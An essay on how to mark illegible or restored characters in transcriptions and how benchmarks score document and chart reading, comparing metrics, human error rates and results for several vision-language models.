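TEI guidance reserves the "supplied" tag for text that an editor can reconstruct with some certainty, and recommends "gap" otherwise. IRT2009's *Epigraphic Conventions*, the key to an online collection of inscriptions, has one sign for a known number of lost characters and another for an unknown number. The same distinction would be useful on an invoice. If exactly one digit is missing, the total lies between 1,408.50 and 1,498.50, but if the number of missing digits is unknown, the total could be ten times larger.

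The dot has a stricter meaning than "probably". Dow (1969), in *Conventions in Editing*, argues that an editor should judge each letter without considering the word around it, so that readers can decide for themselves which contexts are decisive. If only the left upright of a Greek pi (Π) survives, the letter gets a dot, even if no other letter would make sense there. If the upper right corner survives, the letter needs no dot, because the strokes identify it. EpiDoc, a standard for encoding ancient documents, likewise defines dotted characters as ambiguous outside their context.

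In terms of Bayes' rule, the dot shows only how well the character fits the marks, and the square brackets indicate that a restored character rests on context. Readers can then add their own context without counting any of it twice. If a model writes an unmarked 8 in the blurred total because the supplier usually bills 1,488.50, an accountant who remembers the earlier bills will take it as confirmation that the price has not changed, although the model's reading came largely from those same bills. Under Dow's rule, the blurred 3 would keep its dot even when the line items make it 99.9% certain, and the sum would go into a note.

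Editors don't apply the signs uniformly, as AIP's *Guidelines for editing papyri* acknowledge. Some have wanted finer grades of doubt. Dow rejected a proposal to combine dots and brackets for letters with only a small trace left, because no editor could say where "a small trace" begins. By contrast, UNF DHI's *Doubts, Comments and Editorial Additions*, the rules of a digital archival project, let transcribers label unclear or supplied text as having low, medium or high certainty, with a reason. For example, the name "J. Henderson" has low certainty because the signature is hard to read. Such a label gives more information than a dot, but it is only useful if different transcribers mean the same thing by "low".

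### The case for filling gaps, and the case against

Brackets show that an editor has restored something, but not how good the restoration is. Dow describes two extreme positions. On the strict view, which he associates with the editor Johannes Kirchner, an editor should print only restorations that are certain and put the rest in the commentary. On the free view, which he takes from Benjamin Meritt and Malcolm McGregor, an editor may print any wording that fits the space and the likely sense. Meritt argued that a continuous text is easier to follow, that brackets protect the reader, and that a tentative restoration helps other scholars find a better one.

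There is a good practical reason to let a model restore text in the same way, provided it marks what it has restored. The model has the whole page, but the person using the transcription may not. If the model leaves a digit blank when the line items would have settled it, that person has to find the scan and do the sum, or guess with less evidence. Some transcription projects restore text by default. Under the rules of Lyon in Mourning, a digital edition, transcribers are to supply text hidden in the fold of the binding whenever they can.

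An archivist could reply that the marks tend to disappear. Dow gives an example from 1909, when a scholar quoted an Athenian inscription in a reference work and left out the brackets. The word for "elected" then looked like part of the inscription, although one earlier editor had restored all of it except the last letter, and another had explicitly rejected the restoration. The marks can also disappear from digital texts. The Menota handbook for encoding medieval Nordic texts distinguishes several levels of transcription, and the most heavily edited level omits this kind of markup. That is harmless while the more exact levels remain available. A spreadsheet column that accepts only numbers keeps no such record, because 1,4[3]8.50 has to become 1,438.50 before anyone can add it up.

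Restorations can mislead even when the brackets are kept. In an Athenian decree of 425 BC, editors completed a damaged word so that it referred to a board of lawmakers with the power to summon courts. No other source mentions such a board at that date, so the restoration was in effect a new theory about the Athenian constitution, and the brackets were the only warning in the text. Dow thought that restorations influence readers even when they are placed in the commentary. The opposite danger is that a careful reader who cannot tell guesses from certainties may trust neither. Dow saw this danger too, since one historian had become so suspicious of a heavily restored edition that he accepted only what was on the stone.

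McGregor defended free restoration but conceded that editors probably needed some way to distinguish established restorations from tentative ones. InsAph's *Epigraphic conventions*, the key to another online collection, do this simply, by putting a question mark inside the brackets of tentative restorations. The SciFigBench results strongly support making a similar distinction in models' transcriptions. If GPT-5.2 made equal numbers of guesses about recoverable and unrecoverable labels, at most 37% of its guesses would be right, and a single kind of bracket would not show readers which ones to trust.

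An archive needs an exact record more than a convenient one. Burghart (2017), in *Transcription or Diplomatic Edition*, explains that a diplomatic edition reproduces a single document as closely as possible, including its original spelling. A model that fills gaps from context instead makes the transcription more like what such documents usually contain. In the Uruguayan archive, a gap is clearly better than a plausible name, even a bracketed one, because investigators may search the transcriptions for names without looking at the brackets.

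The invoice total is different because the inference can be checked. It is safest to keep the reading and the inference separate, so that the transcription gives 1,4[.]8.50 and a note adds that the line items imply a 3. The note is enough for someone who only wants to pay the bill, but an auditor needs to know that the digit was illegible, because the supplier may have added up the items wrongly and printed 1,488.50. An auditor would normally catch that mistake by comparing the total with the items. If the model fills in the digit from the items, the two will always agree, and the comparison can't reveal the mistake.

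## How exact must a transcription be?

Most measures of transcription accuracy are based on the number of wrong characters. If a model transcribes 1,438.50 as 1,488.50, the reading scores as nearly right because only one of its eight characters is wrong, but an auditor would not accept it.

### Scoring one wrong digit

Exact match, the strictest measure, scores a transcription 1 if it equals the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, so 1,488.50 scores 0. *ICDAR2019 Robust Reading Challenge on Multi-lingual Scene Text Detection and Recognition* (2019), which describes a contest in reading text in photographs, counts a word as correct only if its edit distance from the reference (the number of corrections that the character error rate counts) is zero, ignoring capitalisation.

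The character error rate is 12.5% for the total alone, but only 0.05% for a 2,000-character invoice with no other mistakes. The word error rate counts the total as one wrong word, so it is 100% for the total alone and about 0.3% for a 350-word page.

Researchers who test models with questions about documents, such as "What is the total?", often use Average Normalized Levenshtein Similarity (ANLS). *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (Biten, Tito and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for questions about text in photographs. ANLS divides the edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance) between an answer and the reference by the length of the longer string. If the result is below 0.5, the answer's score is 1 minus that result; otherwise, the score is 0. If a question has several accepted answers, the best match counts. The final figure is the average score over all questions.

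For the invoice this gives 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Biten and colleagues wanted to give credit to a system that understood the question and found the right text but misread a few characters. They chose the cut-off because an answer with half its characters wrong is probably a different piece of text from the image. That is sensible for testing whether a system can find the total on an invoice, but the score says little about whether anyone can use the total it read:

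| Reading of 1,438.50 | Exact match | ANLS score | Error in the amount | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1438.50 | No | 0.875 | None | 0% |
| 1,488.50 | No | 0.875 | 50 | 3.5% |
| 7,438.50 | No | 0.875 | 6,000 | 417% |
| 9,417.50 | No | 0.625 | 7,979 | 555% |

Character-level scoring penalizes a missing comma as much as an error of 6,000, and it gives a total with three wrong digits more than half marks. Relative error ranks the amounts sensibly, but the 5% tolerance common for charts would accept the incorrect reading 1,488.50.

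The measure can also give a correct answer no credit. *ANLS* (2024), which extends the measure to lists and other structured answers, gives the example of 0.199999999 for 0.2. The two numbers are practically equal, but the answer scores 0 because the measure compares strings. *Exploring the Capabilities of Large Multimodal Models on Dense Text* (2024) points out that the measure also penalizes long answers. If a model correctly answers "1,438.50, though the 3 may be an 8", the extra words push the answer past the cut-off and it scores 0, while the wrong answer 1,488.50 scores 0.875.

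Average character accuracy can rise without any more answers becoming usable, and *Keep Images in Sight* (2026) also cautions about this. Suppose a model gets two digits wrong in every eight-character total, and a new version gets one wrong. The score rises from 0.75 to 0.875, but every total is still wrong.

Even exact match depends on what the scorer removes before comparing the strings. *ICDAR2019 Robust Reading Challenge on Arbitrary-Shaped Text (RRC-ArT)* (2019) stripped punctuation, including brackets, from the ends of Latin-script words. This is harmless on a shop sign, but in accounts it would make (1,200), a negative amount, match 1,200. For the task that included Chinese, the challenge removed all spaces and symbols. If symbols include commas and decimal points, 1,438.50 would match 143,850.

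### What the string is for

How much error is acceptable depends on what someone will do with the text. A person reading a letter for its general sense can usually work out a word with a wrong character from the rest of the sentence. In an account number, the other digits don't show what the wrong one should be, and any wrong digit, however close to the right one, gives somebody else's account or no account at all. If a model reads a dose of 2.5 mg as 25 mg, it has dropped one character out of six and scores 0.83 on ANLS, but the patient would get ten times the dose. Names and dates need the same care when people use them to find a person or establish when something happened.

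Amounts are less clear-cut, because an approximate reading is sometimes useful. An error of 50 in one invoice would hardly affect an economist's estimate of the average of several thousand, but it would matter to the customer who pays that invoice and to the auditor.

Running prose can also need to be transcribed exactly. Haaf, Wiegand and Geyken studied transcriptions for the German Text Archive, a collection of historical books that linguists search for particular words and spellings, in *Measuring the Correctness of Double-Keying*. Some errors produced what they call "false friends", valid words that were not the ones on the page. A search for the original word misses such a passage, and a search for the wrong word finds it. They also found 124 errors involving punctuation, spaces or line breaks, which they considered harmless to searches for word forms but potentially harmful to software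 that divides a text into words.

A scoring rule can partly account for this by treating different kinds of answer differently. *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) sets out the rule for ChartQAPro, a benchmark of questions about charts. Years must match exactly, other numbers may be up to 5% off, and most text answers get an ANLS score. Without the exception for years, a model could answer 1880 instead of 1976 and be marked correct, because 5% of 1976 is almost 99. But the rule depends only on the form of the answer. An invoice total isn't a year, so the 5% margin applies and 1,488.50 would pass.

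### When the rater does not know the use

A rater usually sees only the image, the request and the answer. If the request is "transcribe this invoice", the rater can't tell whether the user needs the text for a payment, an audit or a study of average prices. So it may seem arbitrary to fail a reading for an error the user might not mind.

One reply is to set the rule for each field in advance, based on its most demanding ordinary use. Amounts, dates, doses, names and identifiers must then be right, whoever is asking. Gardella and colleagues move in this direction by suggesting that names, dates and identifiers be annotated and scored separately from the rest of a page. Being too strict does less harm than being too lenient. An exact total still works for an economist who needs only a rough figure, but a bookkeeper can't use a total that is only known to be within 5%.

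The rater should compare amounts by value, so if the page shows 1,438.50, then 1438.50 passes and 1,488.50 fails. Identifiers should be compared as strings, because 00417 and 417 may be different records. For dates, practice varies even among professionals. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, note that some studies of medical data count any mismatched date as an error, while others allow a window of several days. They cite earlier work in which differences in counting changed error rates by a factor of two or more.

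Another answer is to grade errors by severity, which suits prose better because nobody can list every important word of a letter beforehand. The German Text Archive's proofreading software lets people report each error with its type and a severity level. A rater could similarly mark a lost comma as minor and a changed name as serious. But raters have to agree on the grades, and an average over them can still hide one serious error among many correct words, so it would be better to report the number of serious errors separately.

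Neither reply requires the rater to guess what a particular user wants. But both assume that the rater knows what the text says.

### Text that annotators could not read

People preparing the reference answers for a dataset come across text that they can't read either. The organisers of the ICDAR robust reading competitions mark such regions "do not care". According to Karatzas, Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Reading Competition Annotation and Evaluation Platform*, the mark can cover text that is partly cut off, low in resolution or in a script outside the contest, along with anything else the annotator considers unreadable. The scoring software ignores those regions, so what a system writes there doesn't affect its score.

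Annotators sometimes treated similar text differently, and context made the decision harder because a person can often guess a blurred word from the readable words on either side. The organisers therefore added two checks. Annotators first view all the words from one image out of context, sorted into "care" and "do not care", and can move words between the groups. Later, someone checks the words of the whole dataset one at a time in random order. In one photograph, people could guess "food" from the scene and "are" from the sentence, but judged both unreadable when they saw them alone. Judging words out of context resembles Dow's rule for dotting damaged letters, except that annotators judge whole words, so they can still use a word's clear letters to guess an unclear one.

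*COCO-Text* (Veit, Matera and colleagues, 2016) labelled legibility on a much larger scale. It covers 173,589 text regions in 63,686 everyday photographs, and 39.7% of the regions are labelled illegible. Online workers had three chances to select each region as legible. Workers then transcribed the selected regions, and any region they still marked as illegible or wrongly transcribed after three rounds was labelled illegible. So the label depends partly on whether workers produced a reading that others accepted.

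The researchers also labelled 1,000 images themselves as a check. The workers' legibility labels were 87% accurate. In borderline cases, the workers leaned towards "illegible" and the researchers slightly towards "legible". The workers found only 84% of the legible regions, 39% of the illegible ones and 57% overall, which implies that about 60% of the text in those images was illegible.

Veit and colleagues measured the recognition accuracy of three systems on legible text in Western script only, and the best scored 82.91%. That system found and correctly read only 28% of the same text, so the accuracy figure apparently covers just the regions it found. A reader who sees "83% accurate" might easily assume the system could read most of the text in a photograph.

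Excluding illegible text from the score also hides words that a model invents there. Suppose 60 of the 100 words in an image are legible, and two models each read 50 of those 60 correctly. One leaves the 40 illegible words blank, and the other fills them in with plausible but wrong words. Both score 83% on the legible text, but 83% of the words in the first transcription are right, compared with 50% in the second. In the Uruguayan archive, spurious additions seemed most likely in the kind of area that a "do not care" mark would remove from the score.

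Excluding unreadable words makes sense in a contest, because without a trustworthy reference answer the organisers can't mark a reading right or wrong, and they might penalise a system that read a smudge better than the annotators did. But they could still record whether the system wrote anything there. Excluding whole words also removes legible characters from the score. If an annotator marks the invoice total as unreadable because one digit is blurred, the score leaves out seven sharp characters. KIE-HVQA avoids this by flagging individual characters.

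### How accurate are people?

A model should not be expected to transcribe more accurately than careful people do on the same material, and people's accuracy varies widely. In the *COCO-Text* photographs, 87.5% of the workers' transcriptions were identical to the researchers', and 92.5% were within one edit. Missing punctuation was the main difference.

Typists working from printed books do far better, especially with double keying, in which two people type the same text independently and a comparison shows where the two versions differ. Haaf and colleagues had 22 proofreaders check 7,208 double-keyed pages from 170 German books printed between 1780 and 1899. They found 830 transcription errors in 9.9 million characters. Some errors affected more than one character, so the rate was 91 wrong characters per million, or 99.9909% accuracy. Accuracy was lowest, at 99.9719%, for books printed before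 1800, whose print is often in worse condition and whose typefaces are more ornate. Companies that sell double keying generally advertise 99.95% to 99.98% accuracy.

These figures count only the errors the proofreaders noticed, so the true rate was probably somewhat higher. The Women Writers Project's *Encoding Guide for Early Printed Books* gives a best case of one wrong character in 20 pages but still tells projects to check the transcriptions they receive. Typists also sometimes correct what they see, much as language models do. One book had the misprint *drs Forstes*, which the typists changed to *des Forstes* ("of the forest"), and Haaf and colleagues counted the correction as an error.

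If errors were evenly spread, a rate of 91 wrong characters per million would make about 0.07% of eight-character amounts wrong. A character error rate of 1%, which looks good for a whole page, would make nearly 8% of them wrong.

Medical researchers measure errors per field, which is closer to what an invoice needs. Garza and colleagues pooled error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008:

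| Method | Pooled share of fields wrong | Range across studies |
|---|---|---|
| One person types the data | 0.29% | 0.04–6.50% |
| Two people type it and a third resolves differences | 0.14% | 0.04–0.33% |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 0.02–3.58% |
| A person extracts data from medical records | 6.57% | 0.70–27.84% |

Most of the studies had no comparison group, and the scanning figure is too old to indicate what current systems can do. The 6.57% error rate for medical records covers finding and interpreting the data as well as reading it. The typing figures are the best guide to plain copying, and they suggest that people get roughly one field in 350 wrong when working alone and one in 700 with double entry.

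Some of the mistakes are in important fields. *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart* reports six errors in 1,100 values that researchers had entered twice from lung-function tests. Two were in patients' record numbers, two in test dates, one in a height and one in a code for gender. A low error rate per value can also affect many people, because each person's record contains many values. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* gives figures for four study sites before correction. At one of them, Gambissara, only 212 of 1.4 million values were wrong, about 0.015%, but the errors affected 123 of the 1,566 people in the study. The project reports an error rate of zero after comparing the two typists' entries and correcting the differences, but this comparison can't reveal a mistake that both typists made.

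With clear print, two typists should rarely make the same mistake, because they seldom slip at the same character. But two careful typists looking at the damaged total would both choose 3, the most likely digit, so comparing their entries would show no disagreement even in the four cases out of ten where they were wrong. The record of human typists therefore supports demanding near-perfect accuracy on legible amounts, but it gives no reason to expect the same accuracy when a digit is too blurred to read with certainty.

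## How accurately can people and models read an unlabelled chart?

A typist can copy a printed number almost perfectly, but someone reading an unlabelled chart has to work out the value in four steps: find the right mark, project it onto the axis, find the ticks on either side, and interpolate between them. A mistake can shift the reading by 1% or by 50%, depending largely on which step it happens in.

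### What each step can add

The bar of 47 in the earlier example is on a 400-pixel axis from 0 to 100. Its top is 28 pixels above the gridline for 40 and 52 pixels below the one for 60.

Each row below assumes one slip and no other error:

| Step | Slip | Reading | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the mark | Reads the next bar, whose value is 62 | 62 | 32% |
| Project it onto the axis | Places the top five pixels too high | 48.25 | 2.7% |
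| Find the neighbouring ticks | Takes the gridline for 40 to be the one for 60 | 67 | 43% |
| Interpolate | Rounds to the nearest five | 45 | 4.3% |

Using the wrong bar or tick is a gross error, and its size depends on what else is on the chart. If the next bar had stood at 46, the same mistake would have produced an error of only 2%, and nobody checking the answer would have suspected it.

Projection errors are easier to predict. Each pixel represents 0.25 units here, so an error of two to five pixels shifts the reading by 0.5 to 1.25 units. That is a 1% to 3% error for a bar of 47, but a five-pixel error would be 25% for a bar of 5 on the same chart. If the chart were 100 pixels tall, five pixels would represent five units.

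Distance from the axis also increases the error when a scan is tilted. With a tilt of one degree, a reader who follows a perfectly horizontal line from a bar 300 pixels away will reach the axis about five pixels from the right place. Following a gridline avoids this error because the gridline tilts with the page.

The reader can also misplace the ticks. For this bar, if a positive number means too high, the combined effect is approximately:

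error in units = 0.25 × (mark error − 0.65 × lower tick error − 0.35 × upper tick error)

The errors on the right are in pixels. An error in the lower tick affects the reading more than one in the upper tick because the top of the bar is closer to the lower tick. If the reader places the top of the bar and both ticks two pixels too high, the errors cancel out. If the reader places the top of the bar two pixels too high and both ticks two pixels too low, the reading is one unit too high.

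Interpolating between axis marks usually adds little error, unless the reader mistakes the type of scale. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so a point halfway between 10 and 100 stands for about 32. A reader who assumes a linear axis will report 55.

Stacked bars are harder to read because most segments don't start at zero, so the reader has to locate both ends and subtract. If a segment runs from 35 to 47, its value is 12 units. Five-pixel errors in opposite directions would make the reading 2.5 units too high or too low, a relative error of 21%.

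### What people can judge by eye

The classic measurements come from Cleveland and McGill's *Graphical Perception* (1984), which proposed that people extract numbers from charts through a small set of visual judgements and ranked these by expected accuracy. Position along a common scale came first, followed by position on separate but identical scales. Length, direction and angle tied for third, ahead of area, then volume and curvature, and finally shading and colour saturation. People read an ordinary bar or line chart mainly by judging position, an upper segment of a stacked bar by judging length, and a pie chart mainly by judging angle.

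They tested part of the ranking in two experiments, each with usable data from 51 participants. In the first, participants looked at bar charts with two marked bars or segments and estimated what percentage the smaller was of the larger. In the second, participants compared each slice of a pie chart, or each bar of a bar chart showing the same data, with the largest one. The instructions asked for quick visual judgements without measuring.

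Cleveland and McGill reported the errors on a logarithmic scale. Converted to percentage points, the typical error in the first experiment was about 2.5 to 3.5 for position and 5 to 6.5 for length. In the second, it was about 2 for position and 4 for angle. For example, if two bars stood at 47 and 94, the shorter would be 50% of the taller, and a typical answer might be 47% or 53%. They describe the length errors as 40% to 250% larger than the position errors, but the upper figure comes from a factor of 2.5, which means 150% larger.

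People with technical jobs did no better than people without technical experience. Many answers were multiples of five, and rounding to the nearest five produces an average error of 1.25 points if the true values are evenly spread. People also systematically underestimated some lengths and angles, particularly in the middle of the range, so averaging more people's answers wouldn't remove all the error.

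About 5% of the judgements in each experiment were off by more than roughly 16 points. Most of these large errors came from judgements of length or angle.

Heer and Bostock repeated the first experiment online, with 50 workers per chart, and found the same broad ranking. Length judgements were more accurate than in the original experiment, but position judgements were still clearly better. When they added pie charts and circles, people judged circles worst, as the theory predicts, but judged angle no less accurately than length. *An experiment in graphical perception*, which compared six kinds of judgement, ranked length ahead of angle, so the order of those two is less certain than the advantage of position. It also found that the distance between the objects affected accuracy.

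These experiments measured comparisons between marks, so they are only indirect evidence about reading one bar against an axis, where the ticks help and a careful person can take more time. They show that people occasionally make gross errors as well. In the test of chart height, Heer and Bostock discarded 46 of 2,880 answers (1.6%) because they were more than 40 units off on a scale of 0 to 100. Inattention may explain some of these errors, but they would still mislead anyone who relied on the readings.

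### Measuring with software

Digitising software such as WebPlotDigitizer removes most of the need to judge values by eye, because it calculates them from the user's clicks on the axes and marks. The remaining errors are small and come from the clicks. If the user calibrates the example chart by clicking two pixels above the line for 100, the program will return 46.8 for the bar of 47, and every other value on that axis will be too low by the same proportion.

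Drevon, Fursa and Malcolm tested WebPlotDigitizer on graphs from single-case studies, which follow one or a few participants over time. Two people extracted 3,596 data points from 36 graphs in 18 published studies. Reliability was high, meaning that the two people agreed with each other, and so was validity, meaning that their values were accurate. Validity matters more here, because two people who misread the same tick label could agree closely and both be wrong.

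*Reliability, Validity, and Usability of Data Extraction Programs for Single-Case Research Designs* (2016) compared four of the programs and found WebPlotDigitizer the best choice for usability, speed and cost. Users found DataThief unacceptable and took twice as long with it as with the other three.

A user can click precisely and still get a value badly wrong. When a user clicks the top of a stacked segment, WebPlotDigitizer returns the height of the whole stack up to that point, as He and colleagues point out in their study of chart data extractors. The user has to remember to subtract the segments below. But a misplaced point is usually easy to notice, because the program shows it on the chart. A biomedical researcher interviewed for the study gave this as his reason for trusting the tool. Another participant complained that with a table from a vision-language model, he could see whether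 a value was missing but not whether it was right.

### Models with and without printed values

In the same study, the 50 charts that Gemini 2.5 Flash read much less accurately without printed values were clean computer drawings, ten each of simple bars, stacked bars, single lines, grouped lines and pies. He and colleagues also tested whether long answers caused the errors. On the unlabelled charts, the average error was 7.4% when they asked for one value at a time and 7.2% when they asked the model to fill in the whole table, so answer length was not the problem.

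The model also had little trouble with the layout; its difficulty was in working out the numbers. In a separate test on 200 charts, it produced a table with the correct rows and columns for 194.

An average error of 7% could describe very different readers. One might be 7% off on every value. Another might be 2% off on 95 values out of 100 and 100% off on the other five, which averages 6.9%. All of the first reader's values would be good enough for a rough comparison. The second reader's would usually be more accurate, but one in twenty would be useless. The researchers also capped each error at 100%, so a reading of ten times the true value counted the same as a reading of twice the true value.

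They then built a larger test, ExChart-Bench, with 3,600 unlabelled charts containing 33,757 values. About a fifth of the charts were real, and the researchers removed any printed values from these by hand. People used WebPlotDigitizer to produce the reference answers for the real charts. Some of the synthetic charts had slight rotation, noise or low resolution, to imitate poor scans. Each model received a table with the headings and filled in the numbers.

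This test divides each error by the largest value in the chart, because an error too small to see can still be a large fraction of a short bar's value. A radar chart plots its values along spokes from a central point. These are the average errors for five of the models.

| Model | All | Bar | Line | Scatter | Pie | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.4% | 13.9% | 9.5% | 7.6% | 11.4% | 39.7% |
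| GPT-4.1 | 7.5% | 10.5% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 3.8% | 4.4% | 2.6% | 11.6% | 28.0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 5.9% | 3.8% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 13.0% |
| ExChart (7 billion parameters) | 4.9% | 5.7% | 7.9% | 0.9% | 5.7% | 3.2% |

If the tallest bar in the earlier example is 80, Gemini's average error on bar charts would be about three units, or 12 pixels. Someone who clicked within two pixels of the top would be off by at most half a unit. Even if some gross errors raised the average, Gemini was much less precise than the image allows.

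Gemini's order of difficulty resembles the human one, with pie and radar charts much harder than charts that show values by position. GPT-4.1 differs, reading pie charts more than twice as accurately as bar charts. He and colleagues suggest that such differences come from the models' training. Reading angles is evidently not inherently hard for a model in the way it seems to be for people.

The researchers made the last model in the table, ExChart, by training Qwen2.5-VL 7B first to locate single marks in a coordinate system and then to fill in whole tables. This cut its overall error from 16.0% to 4.9%. Most of the gain came from the second stage, since a version trained only on whole tables reached 5.9%. The first stage halved the error on bars but slightly increased it on lines and pies.

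The test leaves out some of the hardest cases, because the researchers removed charts with so many overlapping marks that nobody could estimate the values. The ready-made headings may also have prevented some confusion about which series was which. Even so, accuracy fell towards the end of a model's answer. One practitioner had seen a model repeat a single value in several consecutive table cells, which an interpolation error would not produce.

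### Gross errors in the early tests

*CHAT BCG* (Singh, Balian and Martinelli, 2024) shows the difference between small and gross errors more clearly, although the models it tested are now old. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered simple questions about 31 charts typical of business presentations. When the value was printed on the chart, they gave the exact number 84% and 86% of the time. On the unlabelled charts, their answers were off by an average of 55% and 53%.

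Singh and colleagues estimated the human margin of error at 10% to 20% but did not test it. The reference answers were also human readings, so if the estimate is right, part of the apparent error on the easier charts could come from errors in the reference answers.

The average error also varied widely between charts, from 6% to 226% for Gemini and from 7% to 177% for GPT-4o. For each model, half of the charts had an average error below about 34%. If each chart counts equally, three of the 16 unlabelled charts account for more than half of Gemini's total error, and four account for nearly two-thirds of GPT-4o's. Gemini's highest average error was on a low-resolution stacked bar chart.

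The wrong answers to individual questions suggest errors in the first and third steps of a reading. Better interpolation would not have corrected either of the following answers. GPT-4o once read the year 2015 as 2009 and so estimated the value for the wrong year. When asked for the value of one segment of a stacked bar, both models gave the bar's total of 50,000 instead of the segment's 35,000.

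GPT-4o made both kinds of error on one chart of start-up investment. It gave the highest number of deals in a year as 120, a plausible interpolation error given the reference answer of 110. It gave the amount of funding that companies raised in 2017 as 0.5 million, when the reference answer was 100 million.

Gemini answered the funding question with 10 million when the correct value was 100 million, a relative error of 90%. But funding on the chart reached 1,500 million, so the difference was at most 6% of the largest value, and a person looking at the bar might struggle to tell 10 from 100. So *CHAT BCG* counts this answer as a very large error, while ExChart-Bench would count it as a fairly ordinary one.

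Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-4V both had trouble interpolating between labelled ticks. Islam, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Vision Language Models up to the Challenge of Chart Comprehension*, removed the printed values from 1,340 charts in ChartQA, a widely used set of questions about charts. Both models became less accurate, GPT-4V more so. The researchers looked through the answers and found that the models did better when the top of a bar or a point on a line was close to a labelled tick, where little interpolation is needed. GPT-4V also often declined to answer, so part of its lower score may reflect missing readings rather than wrong ones.

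### What has changed since 2024

Much of the difference between the 53% and 55% errors in *CHAT BCG* and the 7% in the later study must come from the tests, because GPT-4o had an average error of 55% on the business charts and only 13% on ExChart-Bench. ExChart-Bench caps each error, divides by the largest value and gives the model a table to fill in. It also has far more charts, so a few very large errors affect the average less.

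Comparisons within one test are safer. On ExChart-Bench, GPT-4.1's error was a little over half of GPT-4o's, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was exactly half. On bar charts, Gemini's error was almost three-quarters lower than GPT-4o's, while GPT-4.1's was only a quarter lower. Models have therefore become considerably more accurate, though the improvement varies by chart type.

It is harder to say whether they now match people. Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, gave eight models and human participants the same 851 questions from six tests. Three of the tests asked for numbers and accepted any answer within 5%. GPT-4V, a model from 2023, did best overall among the models but worse than people on most of the tests.

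The gap depended on how the researchers treated replies in the wrong format. On the ChartQA questions, GPT-4V scored 6 percentage points below people when the researchers excluded those replies, a difference that could have been due to chance. It scored 26 points below people when they counted those replies as wrong. The larger gap partly reflects how well the model followed formatting instructions.

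Verma and colleagues also compared which questions people and models got wrong. No model's pattern of errors closely matched the human one. The gap between people and models was among the widest on stacked bars, but GPT-4V outscored people on pie chart questions that required a number. So a person checking a model's readings can't assume it has correctly read the charts they find easy. Some charts had their values printed on them, which makes the comparison less informative about how well people and models estimate unlabelled values.

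More recent models still have trouble with complicated figures. Evans, Naiman and colleagues (2026), in *Do you "see" what I "see"?*, tested smaller versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 on 200 synthetic scientific figures, about 41% of which had more than one panel. Accuracy generally fell as the figures gained panels and marks. All the models counted histogram bars well when there were few, but increasingly undercounted them as the number grew. A model that undercounts the bars is also likely to have trouble finding a particular one, such as the fifteenth.

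The models also transcribed vertical axis titles less accurately than horizontal ones. Evans and colleagues suggest that the sideways text was hard to read and that the models may have confused the titles with colour scale labels. They don't report errors for the numbers beside the ticks, but mistaking one scale for another would affect every value in the panel.

The task closest to reading a chart was estimating the average of the plotted data. Models generally estimated more accurately on settings that let them reason for longer, and histograms were harder than scatter plots. But the study presents these errors only in a graph, without average figures, and a model could misjudge an average while reading each point fairly well. The researchers also tested cheaper models, so the results are little evidence about the largest ones. Even among these cheaper models, the most accurate setting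 cost about $55 for the whole set of questions, compared with less than $1 for the least accurate.

In principle, a model that can crop, enlarge or run code on an image could avoid much of the small error. Enlarging a bar may make the existing pixels easier for the model to use, though it adds no detail. Code could find the pixel rows of the bar's top and the two gridlines, then calculate the value as digitising software does. For the bar of 47, that could reduce the error to about an eighth of a unit, the limit set by rounding to whole pixels.

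The code would have to measure the image itself. Islam and colleagues let models write Python programs to answer questions about charts, but the programs were meant to do the calculations. GPT-4V's score hardly changed, from 69.5% to 70.6%, and Gemini's fell from 72.8% to 46.1%, mainly because about a third of its programs didn't run. A correct calculation doesn't help if the model has misread the values that go into it. Even a program that measures the image correctly will return the wrong number if the model has chosen the wrong bar.

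## How far off may a chart reading be before it is marked wrong?

Most tests of chart reading accept a number if it is within 5% of the reference answer. If *t* is the reference answer and *p* is the model's reading, the rule is:

|p − t| / |t| ≤ 0.05

With a 5% tolerance, any reading from 44.65 to 49.35 passes for the bar of 47. Researchers usually call this "relaxed accuracy". They have kept the 5% tolerance for years while giving different reasons for it.

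### Where the 5% came from

*PlotQA* (Methani, Ganguly and colleagues, 2019) contains 28.9 million questions about 224,377 computer-drawn plots. Many of the answers are decimals, and the researchers considered an exact match too strict for these, so they accepted anything within 5%. That explains why they needed a tolerance, but not why they chose 5%. In-house annotators answered 5,860 of the questions. Even with this margin, they were right only 87.58% of the time when a question asked for a single value that wasn't printed on the plot. Most of their errors across all the questions came from imprecise numbers.

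*ChartQA* (2022) kept the 5% margin for a different reason, to allow for small errors by the software that turned a chart into a table before a second model answered the question. This reason concerns the systems of the time, not what a reader can see in a chart. *ChartAgent* justifies the same kind of margin as a practical tolerance for chart reading. The rule is still in use, for example in *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (Soarez, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026).

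The rule also applies when no estimate is needed. In *ChartQAPro*, Masry, Islam and colleagues (2025) point out that most ChartQA charts print their values on the bars, lines or slices. If a bar is labelled 47 and the model answers 49, it has failed to copy a printed number, but the answer passes because it is only 4.3% off.

In their own benchmark, Masry and colleagues kept the 5% margin for numbers other than years. But when annotators reviewed each other's answers to questions that called for an estimate, they accepted only differences of less than 1%. It makes sense to hold reference answers to a higher standard than the readings scored against them, but this also means that 5% was not the annotators' own standard for a good estimate.

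### What 5% means on an axis

A percentage of the value has no fixed relation to what a reader can see. On the example axis, one pixel is 0.25 units:

| True value | Allowed error at 5% | In pixels | Allowed error at 2% | In pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 47 | 2.35 | 9.4 | 0.94 | 3.8 |
| 90 | 4.5 | 18 | 1.8 | 7.2 |

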